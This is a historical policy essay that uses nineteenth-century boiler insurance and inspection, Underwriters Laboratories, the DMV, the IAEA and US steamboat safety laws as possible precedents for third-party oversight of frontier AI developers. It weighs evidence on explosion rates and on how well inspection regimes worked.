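# Boiler Insurance, Underwriters Laboratories, the DMV and the IAEA as Precedents for AI Oversight

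## What trust institutions are and the problem they solve

A trust institution lets people rely on a technology or a party they cannot check themselves. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, insured boilers and sent its own inspectors to examine them. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which grew out of a bureau that American fire insurers backed in 1894, tests electrical goods. A US state's department of motor vehicles (DMV) typically licenses drivers and registers cars. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Writers on AI policy now point to such institutions as precedents for overseeing the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

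A worker in an American sawmill in 1870 could not tell whether the steam boiler on the floor below had a cracked plate. Brickwork hid much of the shell, and nobody could look inside without stopping the mill. A normal reading on the pressure gauge was little reassurance, because boilers often burst at their ordinary working pressure after wear or corrosion had slowly weakened them, or so thought Edward Bindon Marten, chief engineer to a British boiler insurer. His *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) listed 1,046 explosions between 1800 and 1866, which killed 4,076 people. He could assign no cause to 397 of the explosions. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, using Hartford's records, reported 170 American explosions in 1880. Of these, 47 were in sawing, planing and woodworking mills, more than in any other class.

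The mill's owner may know no more than the worker. In January 1871 Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, including 47 fractures. They considered 163 of the defects dangerous. The company's monthly report, which HackerNoon reprints as *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, quotes an inspector who found sediment eight inches deep in a boiler. Its engineer said he had cleaned it three days before, and objected to another examination. The inspector called this one of many cases in which the owner "trusts everything about his boilers to his engineer". The figures show that owners could be badly wrong about their own boilers, but they don't give a defect rate for American boilers in general, because Hartford was selling inspections and its customers were not a random sample.

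### Hidden quality and who bears the loss

The crack is an example of hidden quality, a property that matters to the people who rely on a thing but that they cannot observe. The wiring inside a lamp is another example, because a buyer cannot see it.

Insurance can pay for the damage, but it creates two problems. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A mill owner with a generous policy, for example, may put off replacing a worn plate. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to seek insurance most when the insurer cannot tell them from the others. If Hartford had charged every mill the same premium without inspecting the boilers, the owners of the worst ones would have had the most reason to sign up. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers of companies that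 use AI are now in the same position, because they cannot see which models their clients run or whether clients have the controls they claim.

External harm falls on people who did not make, buy or use the product, such as a family living next to a mill whose boiler explodes. Better information for buyers does not solve this problem, because the family is not a party to any sale. Another problem is tail risk, the risk of a very unlikely loss so large that it could exceed what any insurer or firm can pay. A severe reactor accident is the standard example.

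### Four things an outsider can do

A third party is someone who does not make, operate, buy or use the thing being checked. One advantage of a third party is experience. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869) reported Hartford's argument that even an owner with a careful engineer should want a specialist, who will find defects that others miss. That February, a Hartford inspector had tested some corroded plates with a hammer and knocked a hole through them. A third party can still have a financial stake in what it checks. Hartford lost money when a boiler it insured blew up, while other outside checkers are paid by the firms they check.

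Hartford made underwriting depend on inspection. Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Inspection is the examination of a particular machine, site or firm to see whether it is in the required state. By its own account, Hartford insured no boiler until the owner had put it in good repair. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper with figures for 1915, gives the commercial reason. Inspection lowered the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, and spending less on inspectors risked raising it again by more than the saving. Whether insurance makes people safer on balance is still in dispute. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers reduced harm and others in which they failed to.

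UL certifies products against standards. A standard is a written set of requirements that a product or practice can be tested against. Certification is a third party's statement that a product or process met a standard when that party examined it. It doesn't show that the product still meets the standard. A toaster that passed in the laboratory, for example, may have deteriorated after ten years in a damp kitchen.

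The DMV handles licensing and registration, both of which require the power to forbid an activity. A licence permits someone to do what is otherwise forbidden, and the issuer can withdraw it. Registration records who is answerable for a thing, so that the police can trace a car from its number plate to its owner.

The IAEA carries out verification between states. Its safeguards are measures for checking that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The inspected party is a government, and there is no higher authority to refuse it a licence.

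Certification, licensing and insurance provide different assurances, though they are easy to confuse because each results in an official document. A certified toaster needs no licence. A licensed driver may drive an unsafe car, because the examiner tested only the driver. An insured boiler can still have a crack, as the Graves Elevator Works in Rochester, New York, discovered on 22 November 1897.

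The Rochester boiler was four years old and well kept, and its makers had tested samples cut from the edges of its plates. Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector on his round of external checks, had been in the room for less than five minutes when it exploded at its usual pressure of 90 pounds, killing him and the fireman. Hartford's chief inspector traced the failure to a crack beneath the overlap of two plates, where it couldn't be seen from inside or outside the boiler. In a letter printed in American Machinist, Hartford's president, J. M. Allen, doubted that any inspection short of cutting the boiler to pieces could have found the crack. Allen had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the magazine's own writer saw no evidence of carelessness, and Hartford's journal, The Locomotive, had already described this kind of crack twice.

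The Locomotive had also explained what caused such cracks. Boilermakers hammered the cold ends of curved plates to make them meet, which strained the metal. They could have avoided this by bending the ends properly before rolling the plate, so the problem needed to be fixed in the boiler shop, years before any inspector arrived. Hartford could protest to boilermakers, send them printed warnings and decline to insure their boilers, but it could not forbid the practice. An enforceable construction standard might have saved Shields, while a more diligent inspection would not have.

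### How formal bodies took over from personal trust

People who know one another well enough don't need any of this machinery. The sociologist Lynne Zucker argued in *Production of Trust: Institutional Sources of Economic Structure, 1840–1920* (1986) that much business in the United States once relied on this kind of familiarity, which the country then lost. Zucker defined trust as "a set of expectations shared by all those involved in an exchange". *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (Möllering, 2005) sets out the three ways Zucker thought people come to share these expectations.

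Process-based trust comes from past dealings with a particular person or from that person's reputation. A miller who has bought from the same smith for twenty years trusts that smith, but cannot transfer the trust to another. Characteristic-based trust rests on social similarity, such as a shared family background or ethnicity. Institutional-based trust rests on formal structures, such as membership of a profession or the workings of banks and the law. It can hold between people who have never met and have nothing in common.

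Zucker's history describes the shift towards institutional trust. Immigration and internal migration mixed people who did not share expectations, trade reached across longer distances, and firms grew, failed and changed hands too fast for reputations to keep up. Kohn's *Trust in the Changing World* quotes a retelling from the magazine Wired that says banking, insurance and legal services expanded enormously between 1870 and 1920, and government regulation grew alongside them. Zucker writes that "the economic order was gradually reconstructed" in this way.

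Zucker's theory fits Hartford's dates well. As Möllering points out, Zucker saw institutions mainly as a source of common rules and meanings that let strangers know what to expect of each other, and less as guarantors that catch and punish cheats. This gives a reason for formal bodies to spread, but it leaves open whether boilers became any safer.

Another sociologist, Mark Granovetter, doubted in 1985 that institutions produce trust at all. He held that trust in economic life comes mostly from personal relations, and that institutional arrangements are a substitute for it. This is plausible for firms that deal with each other year after year, but the mill worker has no personal relation with whoever riveted the boiler and could not easily form one.

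### Who watches the guardians

In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, the sociologist Shapiro (1987) starts with people who, like the worker, must depend on someone they can neither choose well nor supervise. People ordinarily protect themselves by refusing to depend on others, which for the worker means giving up the job, or by spreading their risks, dealing only with people they know, or writing a contract. But a contract is little use to someone who cannot say what a sound boiler requires and would not recognise a breach. That leaves what Shapiro calls impersonal trust, and many "guardians" have grown up around it: licensing boards, auditors, inspectors, insurers and testing laboratories, including UL. Bodó (2021), in *Mediated trust*, draws on Zucker and Shapiro and describes this method as producing trust by organising distrust, since people can be less wary when someone else has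 the job of being suspicious.

But a worker who cannot judge a boiler cannot judge its inspector either. Inspectors and other guardians have expertise the public lacks, work out of sight and can be lazy or corrupt. Shapiro asks who guards them and answers, "Trust does." Society appoints someone to check the inspectors, the same doubt applies to the new appointee, and each failure brings another layer of oversight. These layers have drawbacks even when everyone is honest, because rules strict enough to prevent cheating also restrict an expert's judgement.

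Möllering contrasts Shapiro with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who did not think this regress was infinite. Luhmann thought people need only believe that a system's controls work, without understanding the whole system. Möllering adds that the spiral starts only if people respond to every doubt with another control, and that at some point they can be satisfied that the system apparently works. Shapiro's evidence does not settle how serious the regress is, because it consists largely of examples from the press and earlier studies and includes no estimate of how often guardians fail. Shapiro also grants that people in positions of trust rarely use their opportunities to abuse that trust.

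One way to shorten the chain is to make the guardian pay for mistakes. Hartford had a reason to inspect boilers carefully, regardless of its inspectors' character, because it would owe money if one burst. The owner still has to trust that the insurer will be able and willing to pay a claim, perhaps years later. Shapiro describes securities swindlers who reassured investors with policies from grand-sounding insurance companies that had no assets and that the swindlers often ran themselves.

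### Trust and safety are different results

Confidence does not protect investors from swindlers, and a certification mark can raise confidence without reducing harm. Shapiro notes that some fraudsters seek inspection or certification, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt examiner, because passing helps them sell.

An inspection can miss dangerous defects without any fraud. In its 1869 report, Hartford complained that state and city laws required only a hydraulic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure. This test took no account of scale or internal corrosion, and Hartford said it had found many badly weakened boilers in places that enforced annual inspection. Hartford was criticizing a rival form of inspection, so its claims should be discounted somewhat, but others shared the concern. In March 1871 The Engineer, a London weekly, listed an item on an explosion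 that showed "the Uselessness of Incompetent Inspection".

Safety can also improve without any gain in trust. A boilermaker who bends the plate ends correctly makes a safer boiler, but the customer may never notice. So a trust institution's reputation, or the number of products that carry its mark, is poor evidence about safety. Better evidence comes from records of explosions, fires, deaths or diversions of nuclear material, along with some idea of what would have happened without the institution. More trust is not always desirable either, since a worker who wrongly believes a boiler is sound is in more danger than one who distrusts it and keeps away. The *Introduction* to a volume from the Russell Sage Foundation's research project on trust describes a change of focus from trust to trustworthiness, and notes that people are often better served by a healthy level of distrust.

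### The question for AI

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has asked which accountability policies from other fields might be useful precedents for AI, and its *Learning From Other Models* records answers ranging from financial auditing to drug regulation. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) also comes up often in the wider debate. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites UL's funding by insurers as a model to repeat. Others cite UL in support of independent verification organizations (IVOs), government-licensed private bodies that would check AI developers against set safety outcomes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that UL's early strength came from fire insurers who needed honest assessments, and that private verification of AI should therefore involve insurance.

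Much of the argument concerns frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Do the cases of boilers, electrical goods, cars and nuclear material give good reason to expect similar bodies for AI, or to build them?

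## Boiler insurance and the insurer's inspector

A boiler of the 1860s was a riveted iron vessel, partly full of water, with a fire beneath it or in a tube through the middle. Steam pressure let the water get much hotter than its ordinary boiling point. When a plate split, the pressure dropped, some of the water flashed into steam, and the new steam tore the vessel further apart. Marten, the insurer's engineer who compiled the British explosion records, estimated that a cubic foot of water in a boiler at 60 pounds per square inch was as explosive as a pound of gunpowder. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, dates the problem to the early 1800s, when Richard Trevithick and other engineers began working boilers at more than 30 pounds. Older boilers rarely ran above 10 pounds and seldom burst.

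Marten feared corrosion most, since nobody can restore a plate that has rusted thin. Scale, the crust that hard water leaves, kept water from touching the metal, so the fire overheated the plate until it softened and sagged. The same thing happened when the water ran too low to cover the plates. A safety valve should let steam out when the pressure gets too high, but some attendants put bricks on the valve to get more pressure. One British factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above them.

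Marten sorted 219 British explosions from the four years to 1870, which killed 315 people. He blamed 95 on faulty construction or repair, 62 on faults that only periodic examination could detect, and 54 on faults that careful attendants should have prevented. The other eight had outside or uncertain causes. He believed that regular examination would have caught nearly all the faults, but his employer sold examinations. The 62, a little over a quarter of the total, are a safer guide to what only an inspector could have caught. An inspector who visits a few times a year can't stop a fireman from letting the water run low between visits. Britain's Trades Union Congress agreed, and from 1875 it wanted the government to examine and certify the attendants.

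### Inspection first, insurance later

The first general inspection service for boilers on land did not include insurance. William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer, often gave expert evidence at inquests into explosions. According to a biography of Fairbairn on Electric Scotland, demand for steam engines in the northern mill towns was so great that people with little scientific training often made them. In 1851 Fairbairn told an inquest in Stockport that an association ought to keep registers of boilers and their safety. On 23 January 1855, 271 steam users formally set up what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, after 635 invitations had gone out. (The Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* gives the date as 1854, the year Fairbairn was recruiting.) Firms within 35 miles of Manchester could join for £2, plus thirty shillings a year for each boiler. In return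 they got regular visits and a written report after each visit.

Under the association's rules, its inspectors only gave advice and took over none of the owner's responsibility. If a boiler burst the week after a visit, the association lost no money. Some owners stayed away because they also wanted insurance, and in 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, later called Vulcan, opened in Manchester to sell inspection and insurance together. The association's committee argued that insurance "would tend to increase rather than diminish accidents" because it would reward carelessness. This is the moral hazard argument, and the committee had a commercial reason to make it. But owners kept leaving for the insurers, and in 1864 the association began to accept financial liability for the boilers it inspected, which Bartrip calls insurance in all but name. The association became part of an insurance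 company in 1932.

HSB, as the Hartford company now calls itself, traces its origin to the Polytechnic Club, a discussion group that several young Hartford businessmen formed in 1857 to talk about science in everyday life. Many people then considered boiler explosions acts of God. The club's members reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality. The company opened on 30 June 1866, a year after boiler explosions on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,800 people. The Manchester insurer had already been selling policies with inspection for seven years, so insurance that put safety first was new to the United States but was not the totally new concept that HSB describes. When setting their own prices, Hartford's founders studied what experience the English companies had.

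### What the inspector did

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected boilers before it insured them. Its advertisement in the January 1890 issue of its periodical, *The Locomotive*, said that it "Issues Policies of Insurance after a Careful Inspection of the Boilers". The same issue reported that the Groetzinger firm, near Pittsburgh, had agreed to insure with Hartford in 1888 and had a date for its first inspection, but its boilers exploded on the Friday before that date. The firm had no policy and had paid no premium, but it sued Hartford for $10,000. The judge dismissed the case at once.

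Inspectors then made repeat visits, most of which did not include a look inside the boiler. In February 1869, according to Scientific American, Hartford's inspectors examined 332 boilers, 84 of them internally. In November 1889 they visited 9,204 and examined 3,552 both inside and out. On an external visit, such as the one on which Patrick Shields died at Rochester, the inspector checked that the gauges, safety valves and other fittings worked. An internal examination revealed more, but the owner had to stop the boiler for it. Henry Hiller of Britain's National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that most of his clients were reluctant to lose the output. In such cases his company had to drop the policy or accept an external examination.

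An insurer could refuse cover until the owner repaired a defect, but it couldn't shut the boiler down. The chairman of Hiller's company told the committee that the company could only decline to renew the policy, and that he knew of owners who had kept using boilers it had rejected, sometimes with disastrous results. Hartford reported that it had condemned 478 boilers in 1889, but these condemnations were the opinion of a private firm and had force only if the owner cared about the policy or the warning.

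Frank Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, reports that the inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and considered 22,077 of them, about one in eight, dangerous. Scale and sediment made up nearly two-fifths of the defects, though inspectors thought few of these cases dangerous. Defective tubes and flues were the largest group of dangerous defects, with 6,683 cases. The inspectors also found 1,489 overloaded safety valves.

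Fitch thought it clear that these discoveries had probably prevented some very disastrous explosions. That seems right, but we can't tell from the defect counts how many explosions were prevented. In 1889 Hartford's inspectors found 8,420 dangerous defects, while the company knew of only 180 explosions in the whole country. If uninspected boilers were at least as numerous and in similar condition, only a small fraction of dangerous defects led to an explosion within the year.

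### What the premium paid for

Hartford's first yearly rates ran from 1 to 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, with a minimum premium of $30. Fitch gives the example of a plant whose owner insures two boilers for $750 each and the machinery and buildings for $2,500, a total of $4,000. At a working pressure of 80 pounds, the rate is 1 per cent, so the premium is $40 a year. At higher pressures, the rate rises in steps to 1.5 per cent, or $60.

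So premiums varied with risk, but crudely. Pressure is the only risk factor that Fitch mentions in these early rates, and it stopped mattering much in the early 1880s. Insurers later learned that sawmill boilers exploded more often than those of street railways and power companies, partly because they got poorer care. The railway and power companies, however, cost insurers more than average in claims. A premium based on pressure couldn't reward an owner who hired a good fireman. Any discipline came mostly from the inspector's demands and the threat of losing cover.

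Fitch also reports that inspection took about half of all premium income. He was writing for the fiftieth anniversary of boiler insurance in America, so the figure is for the business around 1916 and may not hold for the 1860s. If it did, the insurer would spend $20 of the $40 premium on inspection and have $20 left for claims, agents' commissions, office costs and profit. A total loss at this plant would use up the premiums of a hundred plants like it, which is a strong reason not to insure a bad boiler. But for inspection to pay for itself through lower claims, the $20 would have to cut the yearly chance of a $4,000 loss by half a percentage point.

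That is a lot to ask of an inspection, and the pricing formula that Fitch favoured suggests that customers were paying largely for the engineering. With N for the number of boilers, M for the cover in thousands of dollars, and L for an adjustment for the cost of inspecting in different districts, it reads:

Premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10NM

The $25 per boiler pays for a minimum of inspection, along with commission and administration, and the terms containing M pay for losses. A two-boiler plant with $4,000 of cover would pay $50 plus the district adjustment for the first part and $8.80 for losses. The insurer therefore expected to pay out far less in losses than it charged for inspection and overhead. Fitch saw nothing odd in this, because a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being compensated for one. The inspection was worth buying because the owner wanted to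 avoid an explosion, and the insurer's stake gave it a reason to inspect well.

The insurer also had no stake in much of the harm. Winpenny's *Mill Hands and Boilers* describes the explosion at the Fulton Cotton Mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 1867. The boilermaker had patched one of the mill's two boilers three times in a year and a half. After the last repair, the weave-room overseer was told not to exceed 70 to 75 pounds of pressure. The boiler burst at between 100 and 115 pounds and killed six people, including an 11-year-old boy on his first day at work. The engineer, who also died, had told friends and family that he was afraid of the boiler, though it is unclear whether he ever told the owners. The boilermaker testified that he would have risked his own life beside it at 150 pounds.

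Early Hartford policies covered only boilers, machinery and buildings, up to stated amounts. On those terms, an insurer of the Fulton mill would have paid for the damage to its property but nothing for the six deaths. Nor did the courts reliably push owners to seek wider cover. A court later found the Fulton's owners liable, but American employers had so many legal defences that injured workers often got nothing, and British workers fared little better for much of the century. By 1890 Hartford was advertising cover for loss of life and injury, and by Fitch's time a single policy might run to several hundred thousand dollars. This brought the insurer's potential loss closer to the full loss from an explosion. It also meant that one disaster on the scale of the 1905 explosion at Brockton, Massachusetts, could produce a worse loss ratio than any the business had known. Fitch thought such disasters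 were as hard to predict as earthquakes, and recommended the best possible inspection as the safeguard.

### Did insured boilers explode less often?

The number of boiler explosions in the United States did not fall during Hartford's first thirty years. The company says there was almost one every four days in the 1850s. By 1897 there was one a day.

| Country and year | Explosions | Deaths | Source |
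| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1880 | 170 | 259 | Scientific American |
| United States, 1889 | 180 | 304 | Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company |
| United States, 1897 | 365 | – | Winpenny |
| Britain, 1870 | 66 | 82 | Bartrip |
| Britain, 1880 | 36 | 71 | Bartrip |
| Britain, 1885 | 38 | 33 | Bartrip |

The American figures are rough. They all come from Hartford, which relied largely on newspaper reports and, for 1889, counted each boiler separately when several burst together. *Steam*, a manual on boilers, gives 198 explosions for 1887, roughly the average for the decade, and warns that many others doubtless went unrecorded. Some of the rise by 1897 may reflect better reporting. The totals also mix very different machines. The 1880 list includes 18 railway locomotives and fire engines and 15 boats, dredges and dry docks, so at most 137 of the 170 explosions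 involved stationary boilers. Locomotives exploded often, and in Fitch's day most were uninsured.

A bigger difficulty is that these are counts, not rates. American industry was adding boilers quickly, so explosions could double even as each boiler became safer. Testing Hartford's method would require the numbers of insured and uninsured boilers and the explosions in each group, but the company's annual totals combine the two. Its entries for November 1889 describe how far the fragments flew and who died, but not whether the boiler was insured. Hartford was well placed to publish the comparison and had a strong commercial reason to do so if the result was favorable, so its absence from these summaries is a little disappointing.

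Britain has better figures, but they are estimates. Witnesses told the 1870 committee that the country had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers, and Hiller thought that independent bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 of them. There were 66 explosions that year, or about one for every 1,500 to 3,000 boilers. If inspected boilers had been as likely to explode as the others, they would have accounted for at most 7 to 13 of the explosions. Even perfect inspectors could have done little to reduce the national total, because they saw fewer than a fifth of the boilers.

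The inspected boilers were probably better than the others to begin with. One witness told the committee that the firms that paid for inspection had safety-conscious managers, who kept their plant in good order anyway. This is the opposite of adverse selection. Examining boilers before insuring them helped keep bad ones out, and careless owners had little desire for an inspector's visit. So inspection can't fully explain the good safety records that Bartrip reports for the inspecting bodies. He concludes that private inspection was never effective in controlling explosions, and he blames this on its being voluntary rather than on incompetence.

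British boiler explosions fell after 1870, although the number of boilers rose sharply. Private inspection may have helped, but so may several other changes. Mild steel, which is stronger under tension, began to replace wrought iron in 1865, and boilermakers took up drilling and machine riveting in the 1870s. Managers and workers may have become more careful, better medical care may have saved some of the injured, and from 1880 the Employers' Liability Act made it easier for workers to claim damages. Bartrip doesn't try to estimate how much each change contributed, and he couldn't have done so from the figures. Most plausibly, inspection made insured boilers somewhat safer, though nobody measured by how much, and did little for people who worked beside uninsured ones.

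Most boilers in the United States may have lacked effective government supervision, at least early on. In November 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* said that the country had hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and that the states supervised the land boilers so inefficiently that it amounted to almost no supervision.

### Competition among insurers

Bartrip's account gives some reason to think competition weakened inspection. British steam users often took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, because it was a cheap way to get their boilers inspected. With so little money at risk, the insurer sometimes decided the visit wasn't worth making. An owner could then be reassured by a policy on a boiler that no inspector had seen. In 1879 the Bradford Observer proposed that an insurer that had neglected to inspect a boiler should pay for the actual damage when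 the boiler burst.

The evidence for neglected visits comes from that newspaper, and there is no count of how often they happened. It is also not clear that competition caused the neglect, since a monopolist with only £100 at stake would have had just as little reason to send an inspector. Competition also did some good, because losing business to insurers pushed the Manchester association to accept liability for its own mistakes. But it probably weakened the inspector's bargaining position, because an owner who didn't want to stop the mill for an internal examination could look for an insurer that asked for less.

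Hartford was free of this pressure for a long time. It was the only boiler insurer in the United States until 1883, and its first rival had what Fitch calls a "brief and somewhat erratic career". By about 1916 thirteen companies were selling boiler policies. Average rates had fallen below 1 per cent of the sum insured by 1913. The lower rates don't necessarily mean that insurers skimped on inspection, because owners were also buying far more cover for each boiler, and a boiler costs the same to examine whatever the size of the policy. Still, Fitch's warning against saving on inspectors suggests that he thought some of his colleagues might be tempted to do so.

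British inspection bodies did agree that the government should not take over their work. Fairbairn had said openly that one purpose of the Manchester association was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". When three MPs introduced a bill for compulsory inspection in 1869, the association and Hiller's company both sent the government counter-proposals, and directors of another boiler insurer went to London to lobby Parliament. The sponsors withdrew the bill that August without a debate. A parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, then rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. Bartrip thinks the association's inspection service almost certainly delayed government action, at a time when more than four in five British boilers had no independent inspector.

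## Boiler laws and the engineering code

By 1869, when British boiler insurers were lobbying against government inspection, the US government had required it for thirty years, but only for boilers on steamboats. Steamboats crossed state lines, so early state inspection laws, such as Alabama's of 1826, did little to control them. The Supreme Court's 1824 decision in Gibbons v. Ogden had given Congress the power to act. Congress left the boilers in mills and factories to the states.

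Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on western waters in the three decades after 1816, compared with 45 in the rest of the country. Boats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries used crude high-pressure engines that suited a region with plenty of fuel and few skilled workers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that some of the engineers who ran them had apprenticed for only three months.

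### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler exploded on the Helen McGregor at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to look into such accidents. Steamboat owners gave his first investigators little help, telling them that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was studying the problem but couldn't afford experiments. He offered to pay for them, and the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache estimated the cost at about $1,500. Invention & Technology calls this the first federal funding of private research.

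One reputable engineer held that water pumped into an overheated boiler would instantly become steam and burst it. Bache's team tried this and found that the pressure fell, and fell further the more water they added. Low water was still dangerous, but the usual explanation was wrong. Western steamboat men also believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The team raised the pressure in a boiler gradually at an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, and the boiler still exploded.

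The team also tested fusible alloys, which are supposed to melt and give warning when a boiler gets too hot. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, which made it less reliable. Bache suggested enclosing the alloy in a tube, where heat could reach it but pressure could not.

The Institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended an inspection system, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Few people on the rivers saw them. The boiler report appeared in the Institute's own journal and in a separate print run of 500 copies. Long extracts reached a wider public only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included them in a report with a print run of 10,000.

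### Three steamboat laws

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act that July, overhauled the rules in 1852 and replaced them in 1871.

| | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose local inspectors | District judge | Judge, customs chief and supervising inspector | The same three, with the supervisor's consent essential |
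| Inspector's pay | $5 per inspection, from the owner | Salary of $200 to $2,000 a year | Salary of $800 to $2,200 a year |
| Boiler inspection | Every six months, with no set test | Yearly, with a pressure test | Yearly, with a pressure test |
| Licensed crew | None | Engineers and pilots | Captains and chief mates as well |
| Supervision | None | Nine supervising inspectors | A national inspector-general over the supervisors |
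| Vessels | Steam vessels generally | Passenger steamers, but not ferries | Ferries, tugs and freight boats as well |

The U.S. Congress's 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required inspectors to certify whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use", without specifying how to decide. An inspector's only income was the $5 fees paid by the owners whose boats he judged. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they weren't fraudulent. Qualified inspectors were also scarce, because the act barred anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers, which excluded many of the people who understood steamboats.

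The 1838 act also relied on the courts. If a boiler burst, a court was to presume the owner or crew negligent unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many steamboat owners had too little money to pay damages, so the rule was a weaker incentive than it appears.

The 1852 law, which the U.S. Congress passed as an amendment to the 1838 act, gave inspectors numerical standards. Its reference case was a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches in diameter, with plates at least a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors tested it hydraulically at 165 pounds per square inch. If it held, the boat could run it at up to 110 pounds, two-thirds of the test pressure. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this reference boiler.

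The act also required an ample supply of water to the boilers whether or not the boat was moving. Landings were dangerous because boats usually kept their fires burning while they stopped for passengers, but the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped with it. The water level could then fall below the hot metal.

Owners still paid for inspection, but they now paid the $20 to $35 a year to the customs collector. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post. The act also stopped owners from looking for a more lenient inspector. If one board refused a boat, no other board could inspect it until the owner had dealt with the objections, although he could appeal to the supervising inspector.

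These rules were in force when the Sultana exploded near Memphis on 27 April 1865. Voulgaris (2025), in *Sultana Fire*, writes that the boat could legally carry 376 passengers but had more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps. The man who had repaired a damaged boiler at Vicksburg said the captain was in a hurry and wouldn't wait for all the necessary work.

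Stricter written rules might not have saved the Sultana. The 1852 act already provided for limits on passenger numbers and required licensed engineers to report serious damage to the inspectors. It set up inspection boards at New Orleans and St Louis, but none at Vicksburg. The U.S. Congress's 1871 law, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, put one official in Washington in charge of the whole inspection service. It also made inspectors guilty of manslaughter, punishable by up to ten years' hard labour, if their fraud or misconduct caused a death. The Sultana disaster was one reason for the law, though Congress took almost six years to pass it.

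*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note about AI regulation, blames the failure of the 1838 act largely on the details the act left for others to settle. It finds the same flaw in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That explanation is only partly right, because the 1871 act also left many details open, including the type of lifeboat and the strength of bulkheads. But it left them to a board of experts whose rules applied everywhere, whereas the 1838 act let each inspector make up his own.

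### Explosions before and after 1852

Langlois and colleagues tested the first two laws on annual figures for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They divided explosions by person-miles, the total distance that passengers and crew travelled. This gives a rate, which Hartford's counts of factory explosions did not. The western rivers had 12 explosions in 1836 and 16 in 1852, but travel more than quadrupled in between, so the risk per mile fell by about 70 per cent. Averages of their yearly figures show how the rate changed around each law:

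| Years | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–29 | 0.044 | 0.24 |
| 1833–37 | 0.023 | 0.22 |
| 1839–43 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| 1848–52 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 1853–60 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would give the 1838 law credit for halving the explosion rate. But the rate was falling anyway, so the economists needed to separate the effect of each law from the trend. They estimated this equation, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

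ln(explosions per million person-miles) = −18.857 − 0.176 × time + 1.747 × ln(fleet age) + 4.129 × ln(load) − 1.049 × law

Time is measured in years, fleet age is the average age of the boats, and load is a measure of crowding. The law term is 0 before 1853 and 1 from then on. Its coefficient of −1.049 means that the explosion rate was e^−1.049, or 0.35, times what the other terms predict, a drop of about 65 per cent. The 95 per cent range is wide, from roughly 34 to 81 per cent. The coefficient for deaths, −1.755, implies a drop of about 83 per cent. A similar term for the 1838 law was never statistically significant.

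With fleet age and crowding held constant, the trend was a fall in the explosion rate of about 16 per cent a year, although increased crowding offset part of this. The economists also projected the pattern from before the 1852 law forward. For 1853 they expected 0.00950 explosions per million person-miles, and the actual figure was 0.00218. With that year's traffic, those rates correspond to about 22 explosions and five. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with 0.00373 expected and 0.00216 actual. If the projection is right, the law brought forward a good part of an improvement that was coming anyway, though even by 1860 the trend alone wouldn't have lowered the rate to the actual 1853 figure.

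Accidents tend to become less frequent after an unusually bad spell, whatever Congress does, but this can't explain much of the drop. Although seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, the explosion rate on the western rivers in 1852 was slightly below the average for the previous five years.

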